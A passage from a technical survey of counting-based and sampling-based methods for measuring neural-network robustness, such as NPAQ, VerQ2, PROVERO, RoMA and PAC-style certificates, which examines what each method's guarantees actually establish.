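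This method is called volume computation because areas become volumes when there are more than two inputs. The alternative, model counting, counts individual inputs. If x1 and x2 move in steps of 1/16, the triangle with both ReLUs active contains 145 failing points and its two neighbours contain 20 each, which gives the 185 failing points mentioned earlier. Model counting has to assign each of the ten failing points on the dividing lines to only one triangle to avoid counting it twice. Volume computation can ignore these points because a line has no area.

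Downing and Bultan describe a drawback of each method. Volume computation is accurate for real numbers, but a floating-point network only approximates them. Model counting can be exact for the numbers a computer uses, but it is extremely difficult for floating-point constraints. The model-counting tools described below therefore work on networks with much coarser numbers.

### Why counting is harder than deciding

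With k undecided ReLUs, a region can split into up to 2^k pieces. Like a binary verifier, a counting program can skip groups of cases that are entirely safe or entirely failing. But it can't stop at the first failure, and it has to measure every piece that contains both failures and correct answers. Measuring even one piece can be hard, because no known method computes exact volumes quickly in many dimensions.

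#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist, where any single solution is easy to check. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024), Marzari and colleagues proved in 2023 that computing the failure share under a uniform distribution is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in that class. Such a result is plausible because the translation of a 3-SAT formula into a network produces exactly one failing point for each choice of true and false that satisfies the formula. A program that could quickly count failing points could therefore quickly count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula.

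Counting a formula's solutions can be hard even when it is easy to tell whether it has any. For example, if every clause in the formula has only two parts, such as "a or not b", a fast method can tell whether a solution exists, but nobody knows a fast method for counting the solutions.

Even an approximate count is difficult to compute if its error must be small relative to the true number. For example, an estimate within a factor of two must be 0 when there are no failures and above 0 when there are some, so it also shows whether any input fails. But these results concern the worst case, and Boetius and colleagues stress that they do not determine which problems can be solved in practice.

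### Approximate counting for binarized networks

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) introduces NPAQ, a tool that estimates counts for binarized networks. In these networks, the weights and outputs of the hidden units can only be +1 or −1, so each unit is a simple threshold. In the paper's worked example, a unit with three inputs outputs +1 exactly when at least two of them are +1.

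NPAQ writes every unit as a condition of this kind. It adds the property being checked, such as "at most two pixels differ from the original and the answer changes", and translates everything into one logical formula. Each failing input corresponds to a solution of the formula.

The translation needs auxiliary variables, which can distort the count. For example, the formula for "x1 and x3 are both on" has two solutions because an auxiliary variable can take either value, although only one setting of x1 and x3 satisfies it. NPAQ therefore counts the distinct settings of the input variables instead of all solutions, and the paper proves that this gives the right number.

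NPAQ counts the solutions with an existing program, ApproxMC3. It divides the solutions at random into many groups of roughly equal size, lists every solution in one group with a logical solver, and multiplies the number it finds by the number of groups. For example, ten random conditions that each keep about half of all inputs would create 1,024 groups. If one group contains 37 solutions, the estimate is 37 × 1,024 = 37,888. Only the grouping is random; within a group, the solver searches for failures directly, so it can find them however rare they are. If the formula has no solution, NPAQ reports that.

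If N is the true count, the guarantee is that

N/(1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε)N with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here ε is the tolerated relative error, not the radius. The experiments mostly used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. For a true count of 1,000, the estimate then lies between 556 and 1,800 with at least 80% probability. NPAQ is therefore sound only in the statistical sense.

The team tested 84 networks with one to three hidden layers and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Running on one processor core, NPAQ solved 1,025 of 1,056 formulas (97.1%) within 24 hours each. For the robustness tests, the team shrank MNIST images to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels and counted the failing inputs around 30 of them. The table gives the average share of failing inputs when up to two pixels change and when five change.

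| Units per hidden layer | Ordinary accuracy | Up to 2 pixels | 5 pixels | Timeouts at 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 22.27% | 0 of 30 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 27.91% | 0 of 30 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 24.04% | 4 of 30 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 38.70% | 17 of 30 |

Baluta and colleagues conclude that the network in the top row has the fewest adversarial examples, but their figures support this only for five changed pixels. With four or fewer, the network with layers of 100 and 50 units has fewer.

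The guarantee is too weak to support either ranking, because each estimate may be off by a factor of 1.8. The actual errors are probably much smaller. On three other formulas, tightening ε from 0.8 to 0.1 changed the counts by less than 10%, although the counting took about 16 times as long.

The same caution applies to the NPAQ paper's finding that adversarial training increased the number of adversarial examples in 11 of 16 cases. The paper's networks are small and unusual, and some of the increases, such as one from 561 to 615, are far smaller than the error the guarantee allows. The much larger PRBench comparison found that adversarial training improves robustness to random disturbances.

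These robustness questions don't require a model counter, because there are 75 million ways to change five of 100 pixels, and an ordinary computer could run a network of this size on all of them within minutes. NPAQ is more useful for the paper's questions about fairness and hidden triggers, which involve 2^66 and 2^96 possible inputs.

### VerQ2: exact counts for fixed-point networks

VerQ2, the tool that compared the two Parkinson's networks, handles numbers with more than two values. In its tests, every number has eight bits, four of them after the binary point, so values run from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. Downing and colleagues use symbolic execution, which means running a program with formulas in place of specific numbers:

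1. VerQ2 takes the units one at a time and writes each unit's weighted sum as a formula.
2. It distinguishes three cases. The rounded sum may be zero or less, so that the ReLU outputs 0. It may reach the largest value the format allows, so that the output stops at 7.9375. Otherwise the output equals the rounded sum.
3. A solver called Z3 checks whether any input in the region satisfies all the conditions collected so far. If none does, VerQ2 drops the case.
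4. After the last unit, VerQ2 counts the inputs that satisfy the conditions and give a wrong answer.

The conditions include rounding. Multiplying two of these numbers gives eight digits after the binary point, and the network rounds the sum of such products back to four. If s is the sum in steps of 1/256 and n the rounded result in steps of 1/16, the rule is

16n − 8 ≤ s < 16n + 8.

The result therefore applies to the network as it runs, provided the device uses the same fixed-point rules.

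With three cases per unit, a network with N units could require 3^N solver calls. For 60 hidden units and two outputs, that is 3^62, a 30-digit number. Most combinations are impossible within a small region, so the actual number of calls is far lower.

Two shortcuts reduce it further. One is a sign abstraction, which records what is known about the sign of each value, such as "positive" or "zero or negative". ReLU outputs are never negative, so if every weight into a unit is negative and its added constant is not positive, the sum cannot be positive. The unit must then output 0, and VerQ2 doesn't need to call the solver. The other reuses an input that satisfied all the earlier conditions. This input must fall into one of the three new cases, so that case is possible. Together, the shortcuts made VerQ2 1.43 times as fast on the Parkinson's networks and 1.13 times as fast on networks for breast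 cancer data.

Z3 counts the failures at a leaf of the tree of cases (the end of a path) by finding one failing input, adding a condition that excludes it, and searching again until none is left. This needs about one solver call per failure, however large the region is. VerQ2 found exactly 374 failures this way in the region of 2.95 billion inputs mentioned earlier.

VerQ2's result is exact if the search finishes at every leaf. If time runs out or Z3 can't resolve a query, the failures found so far are all real, but there may be others, so the result is only an upper bound on the robust share. For example, VerQ2 found at least 10,179 failures in one region of 3.86 billion inputs, so the robust share there is at most 0.9999974. An upper bound is less useful for safety than a lower bound, because the true share could be much smaller.

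The model counter ABC counts solutions without listing them one by one. It can instead count the correctly classified inputs, which gives a lower bound on robustness. But in tests on smaller networks, it took more than five times as long as Z3 on average. Two other counters could not handle even simple leaves within an hour.

### VerQ2 against enumeration and sampling

Downing and colleagues tested VerQ2 on 160 regions, ten for each of 16 Parkinson's networks with 15 to 70 hidden units. In each region, 11 of the 22 voice measurements could vary by up to 0.2, and the time limit was 30 minutes. The paper reports the sizes of three regions, which contain about three to four billion inputs each. The times below are averages.

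| Result | Regions | VerQ2 | Trying every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no failures | 114 | 56 s | 80,821 s |
| Exact, some failures | 5 | 74 s | 90,262 s |
| Upper bound only | 41 | 1,088 s | 91,523 s |

VerQ2 was over a thousand times as fast as enumeration where it gave an exact answer. However, Downing and colleagues extrapolated the enumeration times by multiplying the measured time per input by the number of inputs. Their estimate works out to roughly 40,000 inputs per second, which is slow for such small networks. A program that processed many inputs at once would narrow the gap considerably.

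Of the 119 exact results, only five are counts of one or more failures. The other 114 are counts of zero, which a binary verifier for fixed-point networks could also have established.

Downing and colleagues also compared VerQ2 with PROVERO, the sampling test used in the adversarial hardness experiments to check failure shares against a threshold. They wrote their own version because the original does not support fixed-point inputs or all the regions they wanted to test. They also added a binary search for the tightest threshold the test could confirm, with a stated confidence of 99% and a precision of 0.001.

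On the 119 regions that VerQ2 solved exactly, PROVERO used the full 30 minutes and still left the robust share uncertain by 0.00195 on average. VerQ2 was clearly better here, but the time difference may be misleading. This uncertainty equals 1/512, the width of the range after nine halvings, and a tenth halving would have ended the search. PROVERO may have reached this width early and spent most of the 30 minutes on the tenth halving.

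On the other 41 regions, VerQ2 took less time than PROVERO (1,088 seconds against 1,715), but its upper bound on the robust share was 5.6 percentage points higher on average (for example, 95.6% instead of 90%). PROVERO, which uses sampling, can also give a lower bound, which VerQ2 does not provide for these regions, so sampling is more useful there.

These results agree with Downing and Bultan's view that symbolic methods work best when there are no failures or very few, and that sampling works best when there are many. The networks tested were 8-bit, with at most 70 hidden units and only 11 varying inputs, so the results are not evidence that VerQ2 would outperform sampling on larger networks.

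### Guaranteed bounds from boxes

A program can also give up the exact count and compute two limits between which the failure share must lie. Boetius and colleagues do this with branch and bound on the inputs. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with the whole region as a single box, knowing only that the failure share is between 0 and 1.
2. It computes limits on the margin in the box by bound propagation.
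3. If the limits show that the whole box fails, it adds the box's probability to the lower bound on the failure share. If they show that no point in the box fails, it subtracts this probability from the upper bound.
4. If the limits show neither, it splits the box along one input and repeats the process, starting with the most probable boxes.

For example, the square for network A at radius 1 can be divided into 64 equal boxes with sides of 0.25. If the program can find the exact range of the margin in each box, then eight boxes fail entirely, 54 are entirely safe and two are mixed (ignoring edges, which have no area). The failure share is therefore between 8/64 and 10/64, or 12.5% and 15.6%. Cutting each mixed box into four narrows the range to between 13.3% and 14.8%. If the program could find only looser limits on the margin, more boxes would remain undecided.

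The preimage of an answer is the set of inputs that lead to it. The boxes proven to fail lie inside the preimage of the wrong answers, so their volume gives a lower bound on the failure share. Together with the undecided boxes they cover the preimage, so the combined volume gives an upper bound.

Like input splitting in binary verification, the method suits networks with few inputs. Halving the sides of the undecided boxes halves the gap between the two bounds, but for n inputs it multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(n−1). The factor is about 2 for network A and 16 for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. Images have too many inputs for the method to be feasible.

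The probability of a box is easy to compute, even if some disturbances are more likely than others. The bounds are valid no matter when the user stops the algorithm. Given enough time, the algorithm also determines whether the failure share is below a chosen threshold, unless the share equals the threshold exactly or ties in the network's scores have a positive probability. Boetius and colleagues do not account for floating-point errors in adding up the probabilities.

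The method was tested on three ACAS Xu networks that all violate the same safety property. A tool by Marzari and colleagues had already computed the exact share of failing inputs for each network, on a more powerful computer.

| Network | Bounds after 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 hour | Exact share | Time for exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
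| N4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

The three ranges still overlapped after a minute, so the order was uncertain. After an hour they no longer overlapped, which proves that N4,9 violates the property least often and N5,8 most often.

Boetius and colleagues also bounded the probability of each of the five possible answers around 25 inputs to an ACAS Xu network, varying two of the five input numbers. These 125 problems took 21 seconds on average. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes on average for similar problems on a better computer, although the two tests used different inputs.

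The method's running time depended more on the number of inputs than on the size of the network. Boetius and colleagues checked whether networks that use census data to predict if a person earns more than $50,000 a year treat men and women alike. Each test with up to seven inputs took less than 30 minutes. With eight inputs, which allow 2.4 billion combinations, the program exceeded its one-hour limit. With four inputs, the time hardly changed between networks of 10 and 10,000 units. But the larger networks were no more accurate on this simple task, so their decision boundaries may have been no more complicated.

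### Splitting on ReLUs instead of inputs

Splitting on ReLUs, as the best binary verifiers do, would help with images. Boetius and colleagues considered this promising but difficult, because the resulting pieces are not boxes and their probabilities take a lot of computation. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) pursued the idea in *BaB-prob*.

Their method replaces the margin with linear limits and computes how often each limit is positive. For network A at radius 1, such limits are

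−0.5 − x1 ≤ m ≤ 1.5 − 2x1.

The upper limit is zero or less when x1 is at least 0.75, so the network certainly fails on 12.5% of the square. The lower limit is positive when x1 is below −0.5, so the network is certainly correct on 25%. The failure share is therefore between 12.5% and 75%. Splitting on both ReLUs produces the four triangles from the beginning of this section, where the margin is exactly linear, and gives the exact failure share of 14.1%.

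Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. They report that it consistently outperforms earlier methods on problems with a medium or large number of inputs, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

The proof assumes, however, that the program can compute the probability that an input satisfies several linear conditions at once. Wang and Tsiotras consider this easy when the disturbances follow a bell curve, but with several conditions even this case generally requires numerical approximation. For other distributions, they suggest integrating the probability density or drawing random samples. If the probabilities come from samples, the bounds on the failure share hold only with a stated confidence.

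## What does an estimate from random samples guarantee?

Symbolic counting takes too long when a network is large or many of its inputs vary. Random sampling only requires running the network, and the number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of layers or inputs. However, the resulting estimate of the failure share may be wrong by more than the stated accuracy, with a probability that the analyst can limit in advance.

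### When every sample passes

Let p be the failure share of a region (F in earlier formulas). A random point from the region passes with probability 1 − p, so N independent points all pass with probability

(1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−pN).

To be wrong with a probability of at most δ, the analyst sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for p. N samples without a failure then rule out every failure share above

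ln(1/δ) / N.

For δ = 1%, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so 10,000 clean samples rule out shares above 0.046%. Reducing δ to 0.01% only doubles this limit. More samples lower the limit but never bring it to zero.

Network B has a critical radius of 0.75, so the region of radius 0.76 contains some failures, which fill a tiny triangle in one corner. The failure share is 0.0000866, so the probability that 10,000 samples all miss the triangle is (1 − 0.0000866)^10,000, or about 0.42. An analyst who sees no failures would be right to conclude that the share is below 0.046%, but wrong to conclude that the region is robust. Finding at least one failure with 99% probability would take about 53,000 samples.

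The 1% limits how often a bad network, meaning one with too large a failure share, passes the test. It is not the probability that a network which passed is bad, because that also depends on how many bad networks are tested. If 10,000 bad networks and 50 good ones were tested, up to 100 bad ones could pass alongside the 50 good ones.

### How PROVERO tests a threshold

When some samples fail, the analyst needs to know how far the observed share q may lie from the true share p. Chernoff bounds, a standard tool of probability theory, limit the chance of a deviation of size t:

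Pr(q ≥ p + t) ≤ e^(−Nt²/(3p)) for t ≤ p

Pr(q ≤ p − t) ≤ e^(−Nt²/(2p))

The direct approach is to draw enough samples to estimate p within a narrow range. Baluta and colleagues calculate that an error range of 0.001 with δ = 1% requires over 55 million samples, which would take more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for one large image classifier. But an analyst who only wants to know whether p is below 10% doesn't need such precision if p is actually 30%.

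PROVERO, their sampling test, uses this fact. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ, and the test has two guarantees:

- If p ≤ θ, it returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If p > θ + η, it returns "No" with probability at least 1 − δ.

Between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable. A "Yes" therefore rules out shares above θ + η, not shares above θ.

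The basic step, called TESTER, distinguishes p ≤ θ1 from p > θ2 for two values θ1 < θ2. According to the paper's Algorithm 2 (the running text misplaces the square roots), it draws

N = (√(3θ1) + √(2θ2))² / (θ2 − θ1)² × ln(1/δ)

samples and compares the observed share with a cut-off between θ1 and θ2. For θ1 = 0.15, θ2 = 0.25 and δ = 1%, this takes 875 samples, and the cut-off is 19.9%. For θ1 = 0.1 and θ2 = 0.101, it takes about 4.6 million. Wide intervals need far fewer samples, so PROVERO starts with them:

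1. It applies TESTER to an interval below the threshold, starting with the one from 0 to θ. If the result is "Yes", p is very probably no larger than θ, and PROVERO returns "Yes".
2. Otherwise it tests an interval above the threshold, starting with the one from θ + η to 1. If the result is "No", p is very probably above θ + η, and PROVERO returns "No".
3. If neither test settles the matter, PROVERO halves both intervals, keeping the ends next to the threshold fixed, and tries again.
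4. Once the intervals are no wider than η, it runs a last test on the interval from θ to θ + η.

Each test can go wrong, so PROVERO divides δ by the largest number of tests it might need. With θ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, that number is about 19, so each test gets an error probability of about 0.05%. These probabilities add up to at most 1%.

In the paper's example, the threshold θ is 0.1, η is 0.001 and the true share p is 0.3. PROVERO needs 4,246 samples to return "No", compared with 55 million for direct estimation. The saving shrinks as p approaches θ, because only the narrow tests, which need many samples, can then settle the question.

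### PROVERO on networks with millions of units

Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on the 38 networks that they also used to study adversarial hardness. The 33 MNIST classifiers have 3,010 to 88,500 hidden units, and the five ImageNet classifiers have about 15 to 50 million. From 100 images per network, they kept those that the network classified correctly. They tested each of these at 11 radii for MNIST and four for ImageNet, for a total of 36,971 tests. PROVERO finished each MNIST test within 600 seconds and each ImageNet test within 2,000 seconds. Fewer than 5% of the MNIST tests and fewer than 2% of the ImageNet tests were inconclusive.

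With a threshold θ of 0.01% and a tolerance η of 0.1%, PROVERO's tests on MNIST used about 80,000 samples on average, 687 times fewer than direct estimation. A "Yes" in these tests only rules out failure shares above 0.11%, the sum of the threshold and the tolerance. If no sample fails, about 4,200 samples are enough to rule out the same shares. But a test that required 4,200 samples without a failure would reject about a third of the regions whose failure share is exactly 0.01%. PROVERO needs more samples because it limits the risk of wrongly rejecting a region as well as the risk of wrongly accepting one.

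The ImageNet regions had many dimensions but were very small, with L2 radii from 2/255 to 14/255. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of length 14/255 spread evenly over VGG-16's 150,528 inputs moves each one by about 1/28 of the gap between adjacent values in an ordinary image file. The tests show that PROVERO can run on networks of this size, but they don't show that the networks withstand noticeable noise.

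The verifier ERAN, run on the same networks, timed out on all five ImageNet classifiers. On the MNIST networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs at radii above 0.05, whereas PROVERO returned "Yes" or "No" in over 95% of cases. PROVERO also returned "Yes" wherever ERAN proved robustness.

This comparison makes sampling look stronger than it is. ERAN was trying to prove that a region contains no adversarial examples, which is much harder than showing that fewer than 0.11% of its points are adversarial. The team also used only the fastest of ERAN's four methods, because one of the others ran out of memory and the other two are slower. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, as the competition results show.

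### Two meanings of "sound"

Baluta and colleagues call PROVERO sound. Downing and Bultan, who cite PROVERO as an example of a sampling method, write that sampling cannot provide sound guarantees. Both are right because they use "sound" differently.

Formal verification allows no false claims of robustness. PROVERO does not meet this standard, even when it works perfectly, because it tests only whether the failure share is no larger than a threshold θ. At radius 0.76, the failure share of network B is 0.00866%. With θ = 0.01%, "Yes" is therefore the correct answer, and PROVERO should return it with a probability of at least 99%, although the region contains failures. PROVERO is statistically sound, meaning that its answer is wrong with a probability of at most δ.

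A smaller δ makes a wrong answer less likely, but the guarantee still allows a small share of inputs to fail. One of the Parkinson's regions contains 2.95 billion inputs. To rule out a single failure there with δ = 1%, an analyst would need 13.6 billion random samples, none of which fail. Running the network once on every input would take 2.95 billion runs and show with certainty whether any fail.

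Sampling has an advantage over most proofs because it runs the actual program. If the tests use the same hardware, software and batch size as the finished product, the result includes the effects of rounding errors. The altered networks that wrongly passed verification because they fail only in certain computing environments would fail on almost every sample tested in one of those environments.

### What the guarantee assumes

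The formulas above require independent samples. A computer's random number generator is good enough, but consecutive frames from a car's camera are not independent, because a lorry that confuses the network in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. Ten thousand frames from ten drives may provide little more evidence than ten samples. The network must also carry no information from one run to the next.

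However, a network may use random numbers of its own. Baluta and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network protected by PixelDP, a defence that adds noise inside the network and certifies a radius within which there are no adversarial examples. At five times that radius, PROVERO still returned "Yes" with θ and η both at 1%, which rules out a failure share above 2%.

The samples must also come from the distribution the analyst cares about. Suppose 10,000 uniform samples for network B at radius 0.76 all pass, and the analyst rules out failure rates above 0.046%. If real disturbances shift both inputs by the same amount, as a change in brightness does, the network fails whenever the shift is 0.75 or more. That happens in 0.66% of cases, 14 times the limit. The calculation was correct for uniform noise, but it does not apply to changes in brightness.

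When the guarantee applies to each test separately, more tests allow more wrong results. If an analyst tests 1,000 images with δ = 1% for each, the expected number of wrong results can be as high as ten. PROVERO's 36,971 tests could have included about 370 wrong answers without contradicting its guarantee. An analyst can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of tests. For 1,000 images, δ falls to 0.001%, and the zero-failures bound requires only 2.5 times as many samples per image. A search for an image's adversarial hardness needs the same correction because it repeats the test at several radii.

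Finally, the analyst has to choose the test before seeing the data. For example, if the true failure share is 0.05%, a batch of 10,000 samples contains no failures only 0.7% of the time. An analyst who discards every batch with a failure and draws a new one has about an even chance of getting a failure-free batch within 100 attempts. Reporting only that batch would make the network look more robust than it is.

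### Leaving the threshold open

Some methods allow the user to choose a threshold afterwards, at the price of more samples. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, present a toolbox with one such method. The user supplies random inputs and defines a set of acceptable outputs. For each input, SAVER computes how far the network's output lies inside or outside this set. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality then guarantees that, for every distance at once, the observed share of outputs within that distance differs from the true share by at most t, provided that

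N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

SAVER's other method, scenario optimisation, looks only at the output that lies furthest out. It guarantees that at least a share 1 − θ of all outputs lie no further out than this one, provided that

N ≥ (1/θ) × e/(e − 1) × (ln(1/δ) + 1).

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tested whether an MNIST classifier still recognises one handwritten 7 at least 99% of the time when strong random noise is added to every pixel. With δ = 0.1%, the classifier failed both the DKW test, which used 38,005 samples (for t = 1%), and the scenario optimisation test, which used 1,251.

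With the smaller number of samples, a failed test is less informative. If all 1,251 samples pass, the failure share is very probably below 1%. But a single failure fails the scenario test, and a classifier with a failure share of just 0.1% would fail it 71% of the time, so failing does not show that the share exceeds 1%.

The two methods also differ in how much they guarantee when the user enlarges the acceptable set. In one simulation, a small aircraft steered by a neural network was supposed to be within 1 metre of the runway's centreline after taxiing 100 metres in at least 90% of runs, but it missed this target. The DKW method, with 381 runs, gave a wider limit of 1.9 metres, and scenario optimisation gave 2.25 metres. Because t was 10% in the DKW test, the true share of runs within 1.9 metres could be as low as 80%, whereas the 2.25-metre limit does guarantee 90%, with δ = 0.1%.

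### RoMA: fewer samples, one more assumption

All the guarantees so far hold whatever the network's scores look like. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, accept an assumption about the scores in exchange for fewer samples. Their method counts a point as a failure only if the network gives a wrong class a confidence above a threshold, such as 60%. They reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. RoMA works as follows:

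1. It draws random points from the region, usually 1,000, and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class at each point.
2. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), using the Anderson–Darling test, which pays particular attention to the extremes. The scores pass if the test's result is above 0.15, which means that it found no clear departure from a bell curve.
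3. If the scores don't pass, RoMA applies the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln(x) if λ = 0. A standard program chooses λ to bring the scores close to a bell curve. RoMA then repeats the Anderson–Darling test.
4. If the scores pass, RoMA calculates their mean and standard deviation and uses the bell curve to estimate how often a score exceeds the threshold. Otherwise it returns "Fail".

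In one example, the scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so if the scores are normally distributed, about 4% of them are failures. Assuming a normal distribution saves little effort here, because failures are common enough to count directly. The assumption is more useful when the threshold is so far above the mean that a sample of 1,000 would contain no failures.

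Levy and Katz applied RoMA to a VGG16 network and all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Only 1,282 images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. With it, RoMA gave a result for 90.48% of the images at radius 0.04, in 37 minutes. In another experiment over a range of radii, it gave a result in 82% of cases, and failed more often at small and large radii than at medium ones. At radius 0.04, the average failure share ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. These averages leave out the images for which RoMA returned "Fail", and nothing ensures that those images are equally robust.

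The Anderson–Darling test does not guarantee that RoMA's scores are sound, although Levy and Katz say it does. The test can miss a departure from a bell curve, and confidence scores can't follow a bell curve exactly because they lie between 0 and 1. More importantly, 1,000 samples contain almost no information about events rarer than one in a thousand. If 0.1% of a region is an isolated pocket of confident wrong answers, a sample of 1,000 misses the pocket 37% of the time. If the other scores closely follow a bell curve with the threshold six standard deviations above the mean, RoMA then estimates a failure share of about one in a billion, which is a million times too low.

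RoMA also tests and transforms the same data, and Levy and Katz suggest that users who get a "Fail" try more samples or other inputs. If users keep doing this until the test passes, they break the rule against choosing a test after seeing the data.

*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) tested RoMA's accuracy in practice by comparing its estimates with exact counts. They differed by no more than 1% on the networks for which exact counting finished within 24 hours. This is encouraging for failure shares of several percent, but not much help for a network like the ACAS Xu network N4,9, whose exact failure share for one safety property is 0.15%.

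### Scores for whole categories, and a proposal for regulators

RoMA gives a score for one input. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) averages these scores over a sample of inputs from one category, such as aeroplanes. The average excludes inputs that the network misclassifies even without a disturbance. The authors stress that the sample must represent the category, and that selecting it usually takes expert knowledge.

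One test of a CIFAR-10 network used 100 images per category and took less than 21 minutes for each. The robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. All the aeroplane images showed an Airbus A320-200, so that score does not cover aeroplanes in general.

To limit the error of the average, gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent scores all lie within an interval of width w, their average differs from the true mean by more than t with a probability of at most

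2e^(−2nt²/w²).

Levy and colleagues set t to 5 percentage points and report that the probability of a larger error is below 0.16% for every category. But they set w to ten times the standard deviation of the observed scores. The inequality requires w to be the width of an interval that is certain to contain every score, and the only such interval known in advance runs from 0 to 1. With w = 1, n = 100 and t = 0.05, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.21, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1. Achieving 0.16% would take about 1,430 images per category. The guarantee also does not establish the order of the categories, because the best and worst differ by only 0.39 points, far less than the 5-point error it allows.

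In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) nevertheless propose basing official certificates on RoMA and gRoMA. A public authority would fix the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances in advance, and the developer would then have to show by sampling that the system stays within the limit. Fixing the limit in advance would prevent developers from adjusting it to fit the results. Neither the developer nor an outside inspector would need access to the network's weights.

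Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the scores are not normally distributed, which often happens when random typing errors alter a language model's input. In two such cases, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, close to the exact values of 94.61% and 93.84%. But with failure shares of 5 to 6%, simple counting would have worked just as well. When the normality test fails, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until it passes, or counting every case. Narrowing the range after seeing the data weakens the main advantage of their plan, although they require the certificate to name the parts it leaves out.

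One paper gives the example of an emergency braking system with a permitted failure probability of 10^−9 per hour, a figure from aviation. It describes the procedure but reports no measurements. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.65 × 10^18 images to keep the error of an average within 10^−9 at 99% confidence, which would take 84,000 years at a million images per second. The zero-failures bound would require only 4.6 billion samples without a failure, or 77 minutes at the same speed, if a test could draw that many independent images from real traffic. The example also compares a limit per hour with a probability per disturbed image, which are not interchangeable because a camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 an hour.

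### A certificate for inputs not yet seen

Another way to certify a whole model is to sample inputs and measure the critical radius of each. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) do this to put an upper bound on how often a new input will be easy to attack. They take the network's confidence into account because they expect confident answers to be more robust.

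An input is a counterexample for a radius r and a confidence level c if the network classifies it with a confidence of at least c but its critical radius is below r. The zero-failures bound applies to a single pair of r and c chosen in advance. With δ = 1%, finding no counterexample among about 46,000 random inputs is enough to conclude that counterexamples make up less than 0.01% of all inputs.

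Blohm and colleagues want the guarantee to hold for all pairs of radius and confidence level at once, so that a user can read off a radius for each confidence level after seeing the data. They plot every sampled input as a point, with its critical radius on one axis and its confidence on the other. The counterexamples to any pair fill one corner of the plot. A theorem about ε-nets, random samples that leave no large set empty, shows that a big enough sample very probably has a point in every corner that contains at least 0.01% of all inputs, in which case any empty corner contains less than 0.01%. This takes 989,534 inputs, about 21 times as many as for a single pair. The number does not depend on the size of the network or of its inputs, because the plot always has two axes.

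If few inputs reach a high confidence level, 0.01% of all inputs could be a large share of them. The certificate therefore covers only levels that at least 1% of inputs reach. Among the inputs that reach such a level, fewer than 0.01%/1% = 1% have a critical radius below the stated radius.

The team trained 40 networks, half of them with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. They measured critical radii with PGD attacks or with auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation program. For auto_LiRPA they relaxed the final limit from 1% to 5%, which reduced the sample to 31,635 inputs. They then checked each certificate against 10,000 test images. The table gives the number of runs in which the test images were consistent with the certificate.

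| Network | Parameters | Radii measured with | Standard training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | auto_LiRPA | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.7 million | auto_LiRPA | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | PGD | 25 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 272,000 | PGD | 17 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 9.5 million | PGD | 25 of 25 | 22 of 25 |

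The guarantee depends on whether the radii come from PGD or auto_LiRPA. PGD can miss the nearest adversarial example, so its certificate only limits how often PGD itself will succeed within a given distance, and a better attack may succeed more often. The radii from auto_LiRPA are proven lower bounds, so its certificate limits how often any attack will succeed. These proofs take longer, about four hours per run for the convolutional MNIST network.

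Of the 230 runs, 211 were consistent with the guarantee and 19 were not. With δ = 1%, about two inconsistent runs would be expected, although some of the 19 may be due to chance in the choice of test images. Blohm and colleagues point out that five of the six inconsistent runs for the fully connected MNIST network came from a single split of the data, and they see a similar pattern for ResNet20. Without these two groups, 5 of the remaining 180 runs (2.8%) are inconsistent. This pattern may well explain most of the excess, but Blohm and colleagues excluded the two groups after seeing their poor results.

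The likeliest cause is the sampling. The team did not have 989,534 independent images, so they made noisy copies of a smaller set. Blohm and colleagues prove how much such a substitution can matter. If the probability of any event differs by at most Λ between the real distribution and the sampled one, the limit of 0.01%/1% becomes

(0.01% + Λ) / (1% − Λ).

With Λ = 0.1%, the guaranteed limit rises from 1% to 12%. With Λ = 1% or more, the theorem gives no guarantee.

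## How can failures too rare to sample be measured?

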